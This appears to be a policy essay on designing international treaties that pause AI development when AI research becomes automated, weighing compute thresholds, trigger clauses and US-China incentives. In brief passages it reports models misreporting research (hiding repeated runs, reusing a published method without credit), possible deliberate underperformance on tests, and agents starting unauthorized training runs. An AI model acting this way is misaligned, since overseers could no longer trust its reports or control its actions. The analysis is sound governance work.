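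A low threshold can provoke political opposition. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for regulating large developers. In October, David Sacks objected that a bill with this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, including much smaller startups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). McCandlish answers that the change might affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do. Sacks's concern about the future is reasonable because computing gets cheaper, but a treaty could exempt companies below a certain size or level of research spending.

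A filter could also be based on all the computing a developer uses. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing among customers, safety work and research that makes models more capable. Independent auditors would verify the figures, and a cap would then limit the share for capability research. In their example, that share falls from 64 to 19 percent.

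This would catch a company that ran thousands of research agents without training a larger model. It would also encourage mislabeling, since the same experiment can serve both safety and capability. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic auditing method could not withstand the pressure to cheat during a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. Even an accurate audit would measure only how much computing power went into research, not whether people or AI systems directed it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the two separately, and a treaty would have to do the same.

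## Is it better to agree now and act later?

All the triggers described so far, from oil shortages to failed safety tests, postpone the burdensome part of an agreement. MacAskill, who proposed the one-month pause, thinks postponement is an advantage, though he lists many objections to his own plan. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks it is a dangerous mistake and has drafted an agreement whose limits would apply at once. Others oppose limits at any date because they think limits would delay AI's benefits or help a rival.

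### Promises that cost little today

Before the trigger, Norland and Sarda paid for quarterly reports and eight inspectors. No developer had to change its plans, so none had much reason to lobby against the treaty. Light early obligations could also attract governments that doubt AI will ever automate research. A commenter on MacAskill's note for Forethought suggested that some countries might make larger concessions because they expect never to have to honor them. If a government thinks a pause would do it 100 units of harm but sees only a 5 percent chance that the trigger will be reached, the expected harm from promising to pause is 5 units.

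The commenter also saw that skepticism could have the opposite effect, because most world leaders do not think an intelligence explosion is inevitable and many might consider a treaty about one a waste of time. A skeptic's signature is also less reliable than it looks. A government that signed only because the trigger seemed remote has never really accepted the sacrifices a pause would require, and it will face them for the first time when it has most reason to break its promise. The oil-importing countries had all accepted the 7 percent rule before 1979, yet few wanted to apply it when Sweden asked.

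Waiting can also do harm, even if the treaty itself imposes little burden. Another comment on the note describes a world that waits for an explosion that never comes and neglects the dangers that build up as AI gradually improves. The OpenAI hacking incident happened while people still directed most AI research, so a treaty that took effect only after that research was automated would have done nothing about it.

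MacAskill considers immediate regulation the most compelling alternative to his proposed convention. Supporters of regulating now could call the convention "buck-passing", and even minimal rules might discourage racing and the theft of model weights. He replies that planning a convention would lead to more regulation before it meets. Earlier treaties support him only in part. Nauru's deadline sped up work on the deep-sea mining code, but the Moon Agreement's undated promise has produced no regime. A deadline gives drafters a stronger incentive than a milestone that could arrive next year or never.

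### What governments might learn by waiting

MacAskill expects the signs of an intelligence explosion to become clearer as it approaches, and more political leaders would then support preparing for it. Researchers might also make better use of extra time later. Amodei compares safety work on 2023 models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion. He assumes that safety research will advance fastest in the weeks and months after human-level AI becomes possible, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. A month's pause at that stage would therefore reduce the risk more than a month's pause today. He also warns that people might decide an early pause had been pointless and be less willing to pause again when it would help.

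But clear evidence may come too late. METR could not measure the acceleration at Anthropic precisely even after it was under way. MacAskill admits that his convention would probably fail if AI advanced far beyond the threshold within days or weeks, since the delegates might not meet in time. He thinks such speed is very unlikely and expects the process to take months or a few years. He adds that if states agreed in advance, the pause could begin as soon as AI reached the threshold. That would save time, but a false alarm would do more harm, and a commenter worried that the panel might declare an explosion merely because AI had met some benchmark.

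Better evidence also helps only if leaders act on it. MacAskill considers the objection that leaders who see an intelligence explosion coming will negotiate anyway, while those who don't will refuse to pause even at the threshold. He replies that advocates can make leaders much more likely to take the prospect seriously.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi were paying more attention to AI risk, but neither had accepted a limit. Concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for their meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that both leaders seemed uninterested in a slowdown and possibly even hostile to it.

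MacAskill also hopes that more capable AI systems could help the delegates deliberate. Forethought's *Article Series* summarizes his related proposal that international AI projects should limit only the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI research, while promoting useful ones such as forecasting and ethical reasoning. He is unsure whether this is technically feasible. If it is, governments could have good AI advisers well before AI automates research.

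However, an adviser that capable might not be trustworthy. MIRI's researchers raise this problem about using AI to solve alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The problem seems even more serious for a treaty, because the AI systems would be helping to write limits on AI. Better drafting would also have helped little with the Moon Agreement, because its drafters chose vague wording on purpose.

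### Before anyone knows who will lead

States may agree more easily on fair rules while they do not know which of them the rules will restrain. If two states had an equal chance of leading, each would want some protection in case it ended up behind. But the United States already leads. Salib thinks China will reject permanent second place, which suggests that China would judge a treaty by the present ranking, even if the limits applied only years later. This argument for agreeing early is stronger if the trigger is distant, because the ranking could change first, than if US developers might reach it within months.

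The leading country has its own reason to refuse. MacAskill acknowledges the objection that the United States could gain "all the power" by charging ahead. He thinks a pause would protect against theft and attack, and he offers two further replies. First, political leaders already hold power in their countries, so they may feel uneasy about a change that could undermine them. Second, they act on ideology as well as national interest, and the United States would be giving up only a small part of an enormous gain. The first of these two replies is more persuasive, and it applies to Chinese leaders as much as to American ones.

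Another objection is that the United States would soon be powerful enough to ignore the treaties. MacAskill suggests that the delegates could build enforcement into them, for example by requiring that further AI development take place through an international collaboration. The United States would have to accept such terms while other countries could still put pressure on it, which is a reason to settle enforcement long before the trigger.

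MacAskill also concedes that a global federation to prevent another world war probably sounded excellent in the 1910s, and that the League of Nations and the United Nations have been "pretty toothless". He points to narrower treaties that did better: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the agreement that founded the World Trade Organization, and the Chemical Weapons Convention. These treaties show that states can accept serious limits, but they are weaker evidence for waiting to act, because their main obligations began when they entered into force or on fixed dates.

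### MIRI's case for limits now

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by MIRI in November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a full draft agreement. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely. That could take decades. They want progress to stop before AI can automate AI research, so they think an agreement triggered by that automation would start too late.

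The United States and China would lead the coalition and make its main decisions by consensus. The draft and MIRI's *Summary* set these limits:

- No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- No one may use more than 10²³ operations for post-training, which is further training of an existing model.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.
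- States must restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

The limit on chips supports the limit on training. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, as in the earlier data center example, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. That limit is low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

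To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, satellite images, electricity data and whistleblower reports. Inspectors would then have continuous physical access to the monitored facilities, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run. Research is harder to check, but Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work, so governments could interview them and watch for signs of secret projects. The United States and China would also use their own intelligence services, since neither would rely on the other's reports.

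Scher and colleagues oppose waiting partly because nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, limits on training are no longer enough, because anyone with a copy can run it. They are also not enough once a model can do much of the work of AI research, because it could find better algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. Governments would then have to control how people use existing models, which would be much more intrusive than limiting training.

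Delay also makes the limits harder to enforce. Chips spread to more places, and governments may build secret data centers once they see how much AI matters. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for the same result to about a third each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. By the fourth or fifth year, the limit would match the power of a home computer. This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as hardware. They add that progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth of progress on its own.

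The technical argument is strong, and events since the draft have made it stronger. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had already crossed the company's threshold for automated research. If they had, limits on training alone may no longer be enough, even if states adopted them immediately.

The political argument is weaker. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to adopt the agreement. It would end the US lead, give up some of AI's benefits and expose sensitive information to inspectors. A state that withdrew would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large groups of AI chips. As a last resort, parties could use cyber or military attacks to stop a project. A government would have to be very frightened of superintelligence to accept those terms, which could lead to war even if it were wrong about the danger.

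Scher and colleagues therefore also describe a gradual route that begins with declarations and information sharing and adds limits later. This resembles a conditional agreement, but it has no measured trigger that obliges anyone to take the next step. Each stage depends instead on growing political support.

Restraint before a milestone can also be much milder. Amodei proposes a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a new model may help build its successor. Lifland reports an estimate that this would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months if the rule started in January 2027 and covered every improvement. That delay is far shorter than MIRI wants but twice as long as MacAskill's pause, and it would come before the milestone.

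### The case against limits at any date

Bostrom makes the most detailed argument about lost benefits. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from diseases and aging that superintelligence might cure. If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, delaying it by one month would result in about 5 million deaths.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that better medicine after a successful launch could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise the average to 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the expected remaining lifespan is 1,400 × (1 − *x*) years, which exceeds 40 whenever *x* is below about 97 percent.

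That result makes almost any pause look unwise, but it leaves out the possibility that a later launch would be safer, which Bostrom's next model includes. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best delay of about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, the best delay is more than nine years. Both models include only people alive today, so anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer wait.

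Bostrom advises moving quickly toward human-level AI, then perhaps pausing briefly before deploying it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). A late trigger would suit him much better than it would suit MIRI. Their main factual disagreement is whether researchers could study a human-level system safely. MIRI's researchers think it might already be out of control. Bostrom worries more about badly designed pauses. For example, if chips and algorithms kept improving while training stopped, AI could leap ahead when the pause ended.

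Other opponents are more concerned about rival states. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Qi (2026) reported his remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In the same article, Chinese experts said that Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who refuse to stop it both aim to contain China.

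Johnson's objection is strong against a pause by the United States alone, but much weaker against one that China must verifiably join. The Chinese suspicion is harder to answer, because a mutual pause would preserve the American lead and Amodei also wants to keep export controls.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that by starting restraint now, states would lose 10 units of value a year for three years, or 30 in total, and would prevent a disaster that would destroy 1,000 units. If they wait for the milestone instead, they keep the 30 units but may start too late to prevent the disaster.

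If the milestone is certain to come, a 1 percent chance of starting too late means an expected loss of 10 units. Waiting is better only if that chance is below 3 percent, the point at which the expected loss reaches 30 units. If the milestone has only a 50 percent chance of coming, the expected loss from waiting halves, so the limit rises to 6 percent.

Both limits are low, which favors early restraint, but they depend heavily on the inputs. If adding Bostrom's lost benefits raised the burden of early restraint to 50 units a year, the limits would be 15 and 30 percent. If early restraint could prevent only half the loss, the original limits would double. Nobody knows the chance of starting too late precisely enough to tell 3 percent from 6 percent.

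The model also assumes that the agreement does not change what developers do before the trigger. But the invented treaty limits each developer to the size of its own largest run so far, which would give developers in both Norland and Sarda a reason to complete an enormous run just before the trigger. Suppose the milestone is certain to be reached and the chance of starting too late is 2 percent. Waiting then has an expected loss of 20 units and is the better choice. If racing raises the chance to 4 percent, the expected loss becomes 40 units and waiting is worse. Basing the limit on each developer's largest run as of the day of signing would remove that incentive, though developers could still race in other ways.

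The calculation also assumes that governments would accept early restraint. If they will not, the alternative to a conditional agreement is no agreement, and it is better to start late with inspectors and a rehearsed plan than without them. A conditional agreement would do harm if it gave governments an excuse to reject early limits they would otherwise have accepted. That risk is small for a general pause, because as of December 2026 neither the United States nor China seems close to accepting one. It is larger for modest measures such as waiting periods, which governments could adopt now and still keep the later trigger.

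## How could a treaty define the milestone?

A treaty that takes effect when AI research is automated has to define that milestone precisely enough for a panel drawn from rival states to apply the definition. The drafters could use the share of research that AI systems lead, how much AI speeds up research, how well AI performs on specified research tasks, or whether named steps go ahead without human approval.

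The data for such a clause are poor. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, found that the existing evidence was insufficient for measuring automated AI research and came almost entirely from what companies chose to release. Companies have released more since then, but OpenAI and Anthropic measure different things, and nobody could convert one company's figures into the other's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how much the company uses AI agents relative to its labor costs, how researchers spend their time, and how many experiments they run. Anthropic reports how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

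### The share of research that AI leads

> The trigger occurs when, in two consecutive quarters, AI systems choose the experiments and interpret the results in at least half of the research projects that any one developer completes.

To apply this clause, inspectors would need a complete list of a developer's projects and a record of who made the main decisions in each. They would also need a rule for weighing a two-day tuning job against a year's work on a new training method. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a new way to track AI research automation. O\*NET is the US Labor Department's catalog of the tasks in each occupation, and a treaty would need something like it for AI research.

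Without such a rule, a developer could change its share by regrouping projects. If AI systems led 60 of its 100 projects, it could combine those 60 into 30 larger ones and report 30 out of 70, or 43 percent. A deeper objection, made in a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, is that AI changes what work a company does, so the fraction AI performs is hard to interpret. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which Anthropic counts as work that would not otherwise have happened. Such work raises the AI share without replacing anything people used to do.

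One such measure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic made both estimates by having its own models rate the work.

Using models as raters is practical because AI output takes people so long to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. But a Claude model rating Claude's work may share its blind spots. Models also misreport research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated near-identical training runs, which let random variation make a useless method look better. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats,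 and Fable's mentioned them only in passing.

The 26 percent could be too high if the rater credited Claude with an idea that a researcher suggested over lunch, or too low if it treated a person's routine sign-off as leadership. The rise since February is more convincing than the figure itself, provided that the same model rated February and August under the same instructions. If a newer Claude rated August, the change of rater could explain part of the rise.

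A treaty could therefore name the rating model, require that a frozen copy be kept, and have people from both states rate a random sample of projects without seeing the model's answers. The sample would have to be large. Near a 50 percent threshold, a sample of 200 projects gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and narrowing that to 2 points takes about 2,400 projects.

Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who are to monitor these measures. The company expects the numbers to change if developers coordinate on pacing. A treaty would give every developer a reason to change them, so the parties would benefit from collecting the figures for about a year before basing any obligations on them.

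### The factor by which AI speeds up research

> The trigger occurs when any developer's most capable models, released or not, improve for six months at twice the rate they averaged between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI assistance accounts for most of the increase.

The measured acceleration depends on which dates are compared. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's October finding at Anthropic used that period as its baseline. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe the same finding as twice the pace of a year earlier. If a treaty always compared a developer with itself a year before, a company that doubled its pace in 2026 and then held it steady would score 1, meaning no acceleration, by the end of 2027.

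The words "released or not" also matter. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but that they can no longer argue this once internal models are included. The November capability update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models, so similar evidence would not be enough for this clause.

Even with internal data, the panel might not reach an answer, since METR's range for Anthropic ran from well below 2 to well above it. In August, Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). After METR's report, METR staff member Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

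"Twice as fast" could also mean either that researchers work twice as fast or that research progresses twice as fast. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. Overall progress speeds up by less than individual output because experiments still take time and computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times faster. It cites an AI Futures Project model that puts the figure at about eight, and Anthropic's estimate implies about 40. A clause that didn't specify which meaning applied could take effect at any of these levels.

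An experiment can measure part of the speedup directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8. Random assignment helps guard against people overestimating their own speedup. But the pilot compared only two models on one task chosen by METR, so it could not measure how much faster the company as a whole was advancing.

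In theory, a developer could avoid meeting the speed-up clause by not testing its best model, or by attributing the gains to new chips. A developer that wanted to meet the clause could hold back test results and report them all in one six-month period.

### Performance on set research tasks

> The trigger is met when an AI system that any developer uses, working without human help and within a stated computing budget, matches expert researchers on at least ten of twenty sealed research tasks.

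This clause requires the least information from inside a company: access to its best systems, a supply of tasks, and results from human experts for comparison.

The best-known measure of this type is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete at a given level of reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR times people on a large set of software tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the agents' chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50 percent. METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which is shorter. A 50 percent horizon of 12 hours means that the agent is as likely to fail as to succeed on a task that takes an expert 12 hours, not that the agent works for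 12 hours.

The horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR's update of November 20, 2026 puts recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach four work weeks in a little over seven months.

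A treaty could set a time horizon of four weeks as its trigger, and disputes over the statistical methods would probably be manageable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calculates that one modelling choice, capping task length at eight hours, lowers the 50 percent horizon by 10 to 15 percent. At the current pace, that is two to four weeks of progress.

The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. The November update added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but this is much harder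 for questions such as which research direction to pursue.

A clause based only on checkable tasks would therefore take effect early. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. By September, METR (2026) judged a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be another substantial step up on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research.

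Owen and Bye's test comes closer to research because it required models to come up with an idea as well as carry it out. They gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol achieved 15 percent of the paper's gain, after the researchers adjusted for its slower training and excluded gains from repeated runs. The test covers only one invention.

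The test also went out of date almost immediately. Models released before Owen and Bye finished their write-up had apparently memorized the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it. A treaty would need a steady supply of unpublished results, perhaps half from each party.

A developer could avoid triggering the task clause by submitting an older model or by training its best model to do badly on anything that resembled the test. It could also trigger the clause without automating much research, by training a model heavily on problems similar to those in the test.

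### The absence of human approval

> The trigger occurs when any developer lets an AI system, without prior approval from a named person, start a training run above an agreed size, change how a successor is trained, or decide that a successor has passed its safety tests.

A treaty could define the milestone as an AI system improving itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Scientists meeting in Beijing in March 2024 called for a red line against this. Inspectors would need only a log of decisions and the names of the people who approved them.

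Approval logs are easy to produce without real oversight. If one engineer has to approve 200 requests in an eight-hour day, each request gets less than two and a half minutes on average. The log would be complete even if the engineer understood almost none of the requests. Inspectors could ask approvers to explain a random sample of their decisions, which would at least show whether they had read the requests.

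This clause also depends more on a developer's choice than on what its AI can do. A company could automate nearly everything and keep one person to sign off. I think it would work better to require human approval from the treaty's first day and treat failure to obtain it as a breach.

### The "Bare Minimum" thresholds

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) started from the Beijing red line because the criteria for meaningful human approval were still unclear. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Six of its 13 authors worked at Chinese organizations (Shanghai AI Lab, Fudan University, Tsinghua University and Concordia AI), and the other seven worked at Redwood Research, the Safe AI Forum, FAR AI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. None of the 13 represented a government, but the paper shows that researchers at Chinese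 and Western organizations can agree on a description of the milestone.

The paper sets two thresholds. A developer reaches Threshold One when going without AI agents in its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. The suggested indicators are the volume of code that agents write on their own, whether agents can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. By this point, developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorized training runs.

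Threshold Two is the point at which AI agents could improve rapidly, for example within a year, to catastrophic capabilities, meaning those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. To do so, the agents would need at most the help of a handful of people with generic technical skills, and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By then, developers should rapidly tell their home governments about catastrophic risks, and their security should stop both people and AI systems from stealing critical software. The earlier indicators still apply, and developers might also track the pace of algorithmic progress, run controlled trials of how much agents help employees, and follow scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues propose no specific metric for Threshold Two because the necessary evidence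 is hard to specify in advance.

They call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action", and both would be difficult to apply as treaty text. Threshold One at least allows a rough calculation. If laying off half the staff cuts output by half, a developer passes it once AI agents more than double what its staff produce. The median estimate in Anthropic's March 2026 poll was a factor of four, so by its employees' estimate the company had already passed the threshold, though few people would say that AI was running its research at the time.

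The four recommendations are more useful for a treaty than the thresholds. They are meant to be in place before the thresholds are reached, and Clymer and colleagues thought that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. Drafters could turn the recommendations into standing duties.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the specimen clauses to situations that a panel would probably meet.

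| Case | Share clause | Speed-up clause | Task clause | Approval clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes nearly all the code, but people choose the experiments | Not met | Met if progress has doubled, mostly because of AI | Depends on whether the tasks require original ideas | Not met |
| A laboratory uses a rival's model | Counts, because the clause covers any AI system | Counts, if the laboratory's own models improve faster | Counts, because the clause covers any system in use | Counts |
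| A firm dismisses staff | Share rises without any new AI work | Unchanged, or progress slows | Unchanged | Fewer people approve the same number of decisions |
| The work is classified | Counts, but the project list is secret | Counts, but the test scores are secret | A government could run the test and report only the score | Counts, but the log is secret |

Anthropic was close to the first case in the autumn of 2026. Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions but led only about a quarter of its research and development, while METR estimated that the pace of progress had doubled. Anthropic had arguably met the speed-up clause but was far from meeting the share clause. Drafters therefore have to decide which danger they want the treaty to address. If they fear that capabilities will outrun safety work, it matters little whether people or AI chose the experiments. If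 they fear that people will stop understanding how AI systems are made, AI's share of the work matters more. A trigger based on the volume of code would address neither concern. A post on the Redwood Research blog guessed that 90 percent AI-written code would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code easy to produce.

A laboratory's use of a rival's model is a problem only if the treaty is carelessly worded. Suppose Sarda's largest laboratory gives up its own system and rents one from Norland. Under a clause that covers only "the developer's own AI systems", none of the laboratory's automation would count. Renting also helps inspectors, because they can compare the model owner's usage records with the laboratory's. If the laboratory runs a copy of the model on its own chips, the owner no longer has those records.

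Dismissing researchers could push a firm past the threshold even if its AI systems did no more work than before. Suppose AI systems lead 40 of a firm's 100 projects and people lead the other 60. If the firm dismisses half its researchers and the rest complete 30 projects, the AI share rises from 40 to 57 percent. The treaty could ignore a rise in the share if the firm's total output fell. If output did not fall after the dismissals, the rise should count, because AI would have replaced the researchers.

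Gradual changes in staffing have the same effect and are harder to spot. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring as its use of agents grew. By August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Measured by hours, AI did about 86 percent of the company's work that month, while Claude led 26 percent of research and development. If a treaty referred only to "the share of work done by AI," each side could choose which figure to use.

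An exemption for classified work would defeat any of the four clauses, because a government could move its most automated laboratory into a military program. The treaty should state that classified research counts toward the milestone. Sealed tasks are the least intrusive way to include it, though the other party would still need a reason to believe the score.

No single clause handles all four cases, but the share and task clauses have different weaknesses. Dismissing staff raises the share but doesn't change the task score, and a model that deliberately fails a test doesn't change the project records. The parties could agree to start notification and joint testing when either clause is met, and to limit training only when both are met. A developer could then avoid the limits by keeping just one of the two figures low, so the joint testers should have the power to correct either figure based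 on what they find inside the company.

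## Why would rival states want different triggers?

The share, speed-up and task clauses would each take effect when "any" developer meets them, so the first developer to meet one, anywhere, would trigger it for both Norland and Sarda. That wording determines which state gives up more. Depending on the wording, the follower could end up level with the leader or a year behind it, even if both governments measured AI research automation in the same way.

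### A six-month gap under three rules

Suppose Sarda is six months behind Norland, and the agreement requires a complete pause once it activates. Both states progress at the same pace until they cross the milestone, and automated research doubles each state's pace after it crosses. The table measures progress in months at the original pace.

| Who is bound, and when | Norland when both have stopped | Sarda when both have stopped | Norland's lead |
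|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at the first crossing | At the milestone | 6 months below it | 6 months |
| Each state, at its own crossing | At the milestone | At the milestone | None |
| Nobody, until both have crossed | 12 months above it | At the milestone | 12 months |

The first rule keeps the gap between Norland and Sarda fixed. The second makes Norland wait while Sarda catches up to the threshold. The third gives Norland six more months without limits, which at the doubled pace is enough for twelve months of progress at the original pace.

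If Norland cared only about its lead, it would want the third rule most and the second least. Sarda would want the reverse. Both would rank the first rule second, which makes it the natural compromise. It is also the safest rule, because only one state reaches the milestone and neither passes it. The third rule is the most dangerous, and it gives Norland a reason to hold Sarda back, for example with export controls, because each month of delay for Sarda is another month without limits.

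Each state will also compare the rules with having no agreement. Without one, Norland's lead would grow to 12 months by the time Sarda crossed, so freezing the lead at six months should appeal to Sarda unless it expects to overtake Norland later. The first rule would halve Norland's future lead, so Norland would accept it only if it feared losing control of its own systems or what Sarda might do.

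These results assume that the pause lasts. If each state pauses for six months from its own crossing, Norland resumes just as Sarda stops, and Norland is 12 months ahead by the time Sarda may resume. The second rule then doesn't help the follower, so Sarda's negotiators would have to examine the rule for ending the pause as closely as the trigger.

### A wider gap, or an uncertain lead

If the gap is one month, the three rules leave Norland one month ahead, level, or two months ahead, respectively, so the states have little reason to argue over which rule to use. If the gap is a year, the rules leave Norland 12 months ahead, level, or 24 months ahead. The second and third rules also don't bind everyone until the gap has passed.

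The choice of rule matters less when a government is unsure who leads. If it sees a 70 percent chance that it is six months ahead and a 30 percent chance that it is six months behind, its expected lead is 2.4 months under the first rule, zero under the second and 4.8 months under the third. At even odds, its expected lead is zero under all three, and a cautious government would choose the second because it rules out ending up a year behind.

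Overconfidence is a problem because it could lead both governments to prefer the third rule, which lets the leader go furthest past the milestone. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of leading, they could agree on that rule quickly.

The choice of measure can change which state reaches a trigger first. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 percent of its newly committed code. Anthropic's figure of more than 80 percent is for May. The two companies may count differently, and Anthropic could have passed 80 percent earlier, but a company from the trailing state could plausibly have set off a code-based trigger before one from the leading state.

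### How large is the American lead?

The Council on Foreign Relations estimates the gap at six months to a year, which is close to the example. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), a Chinese commentary, concludes that the gap keeps narrowing. It cites Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026. Kimi K3 came fourth of 189 models in the overall ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. This ranking measures general capability and excludes models that companies keep for internal use, so it could show a narrow gap while automated research was widening the real one.

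Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to all the computing power available to Chinese firms. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent American computing power, the ratio peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls to 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030. If Washington enforces strict controls, the ratio reaches 12 to 1 in 2027 and is between 5 to 1 and 17 to 1 by 2030, depending on how many chips China can make.

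A follower that expected a ratio of 17 to 1 should be glad to freeze a six-month gap, while one that expected 3 to 1 might do better by waiting. China's view of a trigger will therefore depend partly on how it expects its own chip factories to perform, and it has no reason to share that forecast.

### Permanently second

Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in October 2026 that China will reject permanent second place, an objection to deals like the first rule. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they had already treated a Chinese model that matched OpenAI's o1 as a reason to collaborate.

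Chinese statements fit their premise. *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu, 2026) presents faster AI development as a strategic question for China and attributes that view to Xi Jinping. Yu heads a state research academy and was writing in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies describe. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they can "also feel the risks" (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Under the first rule, those developers would have to stop before they reached that point.

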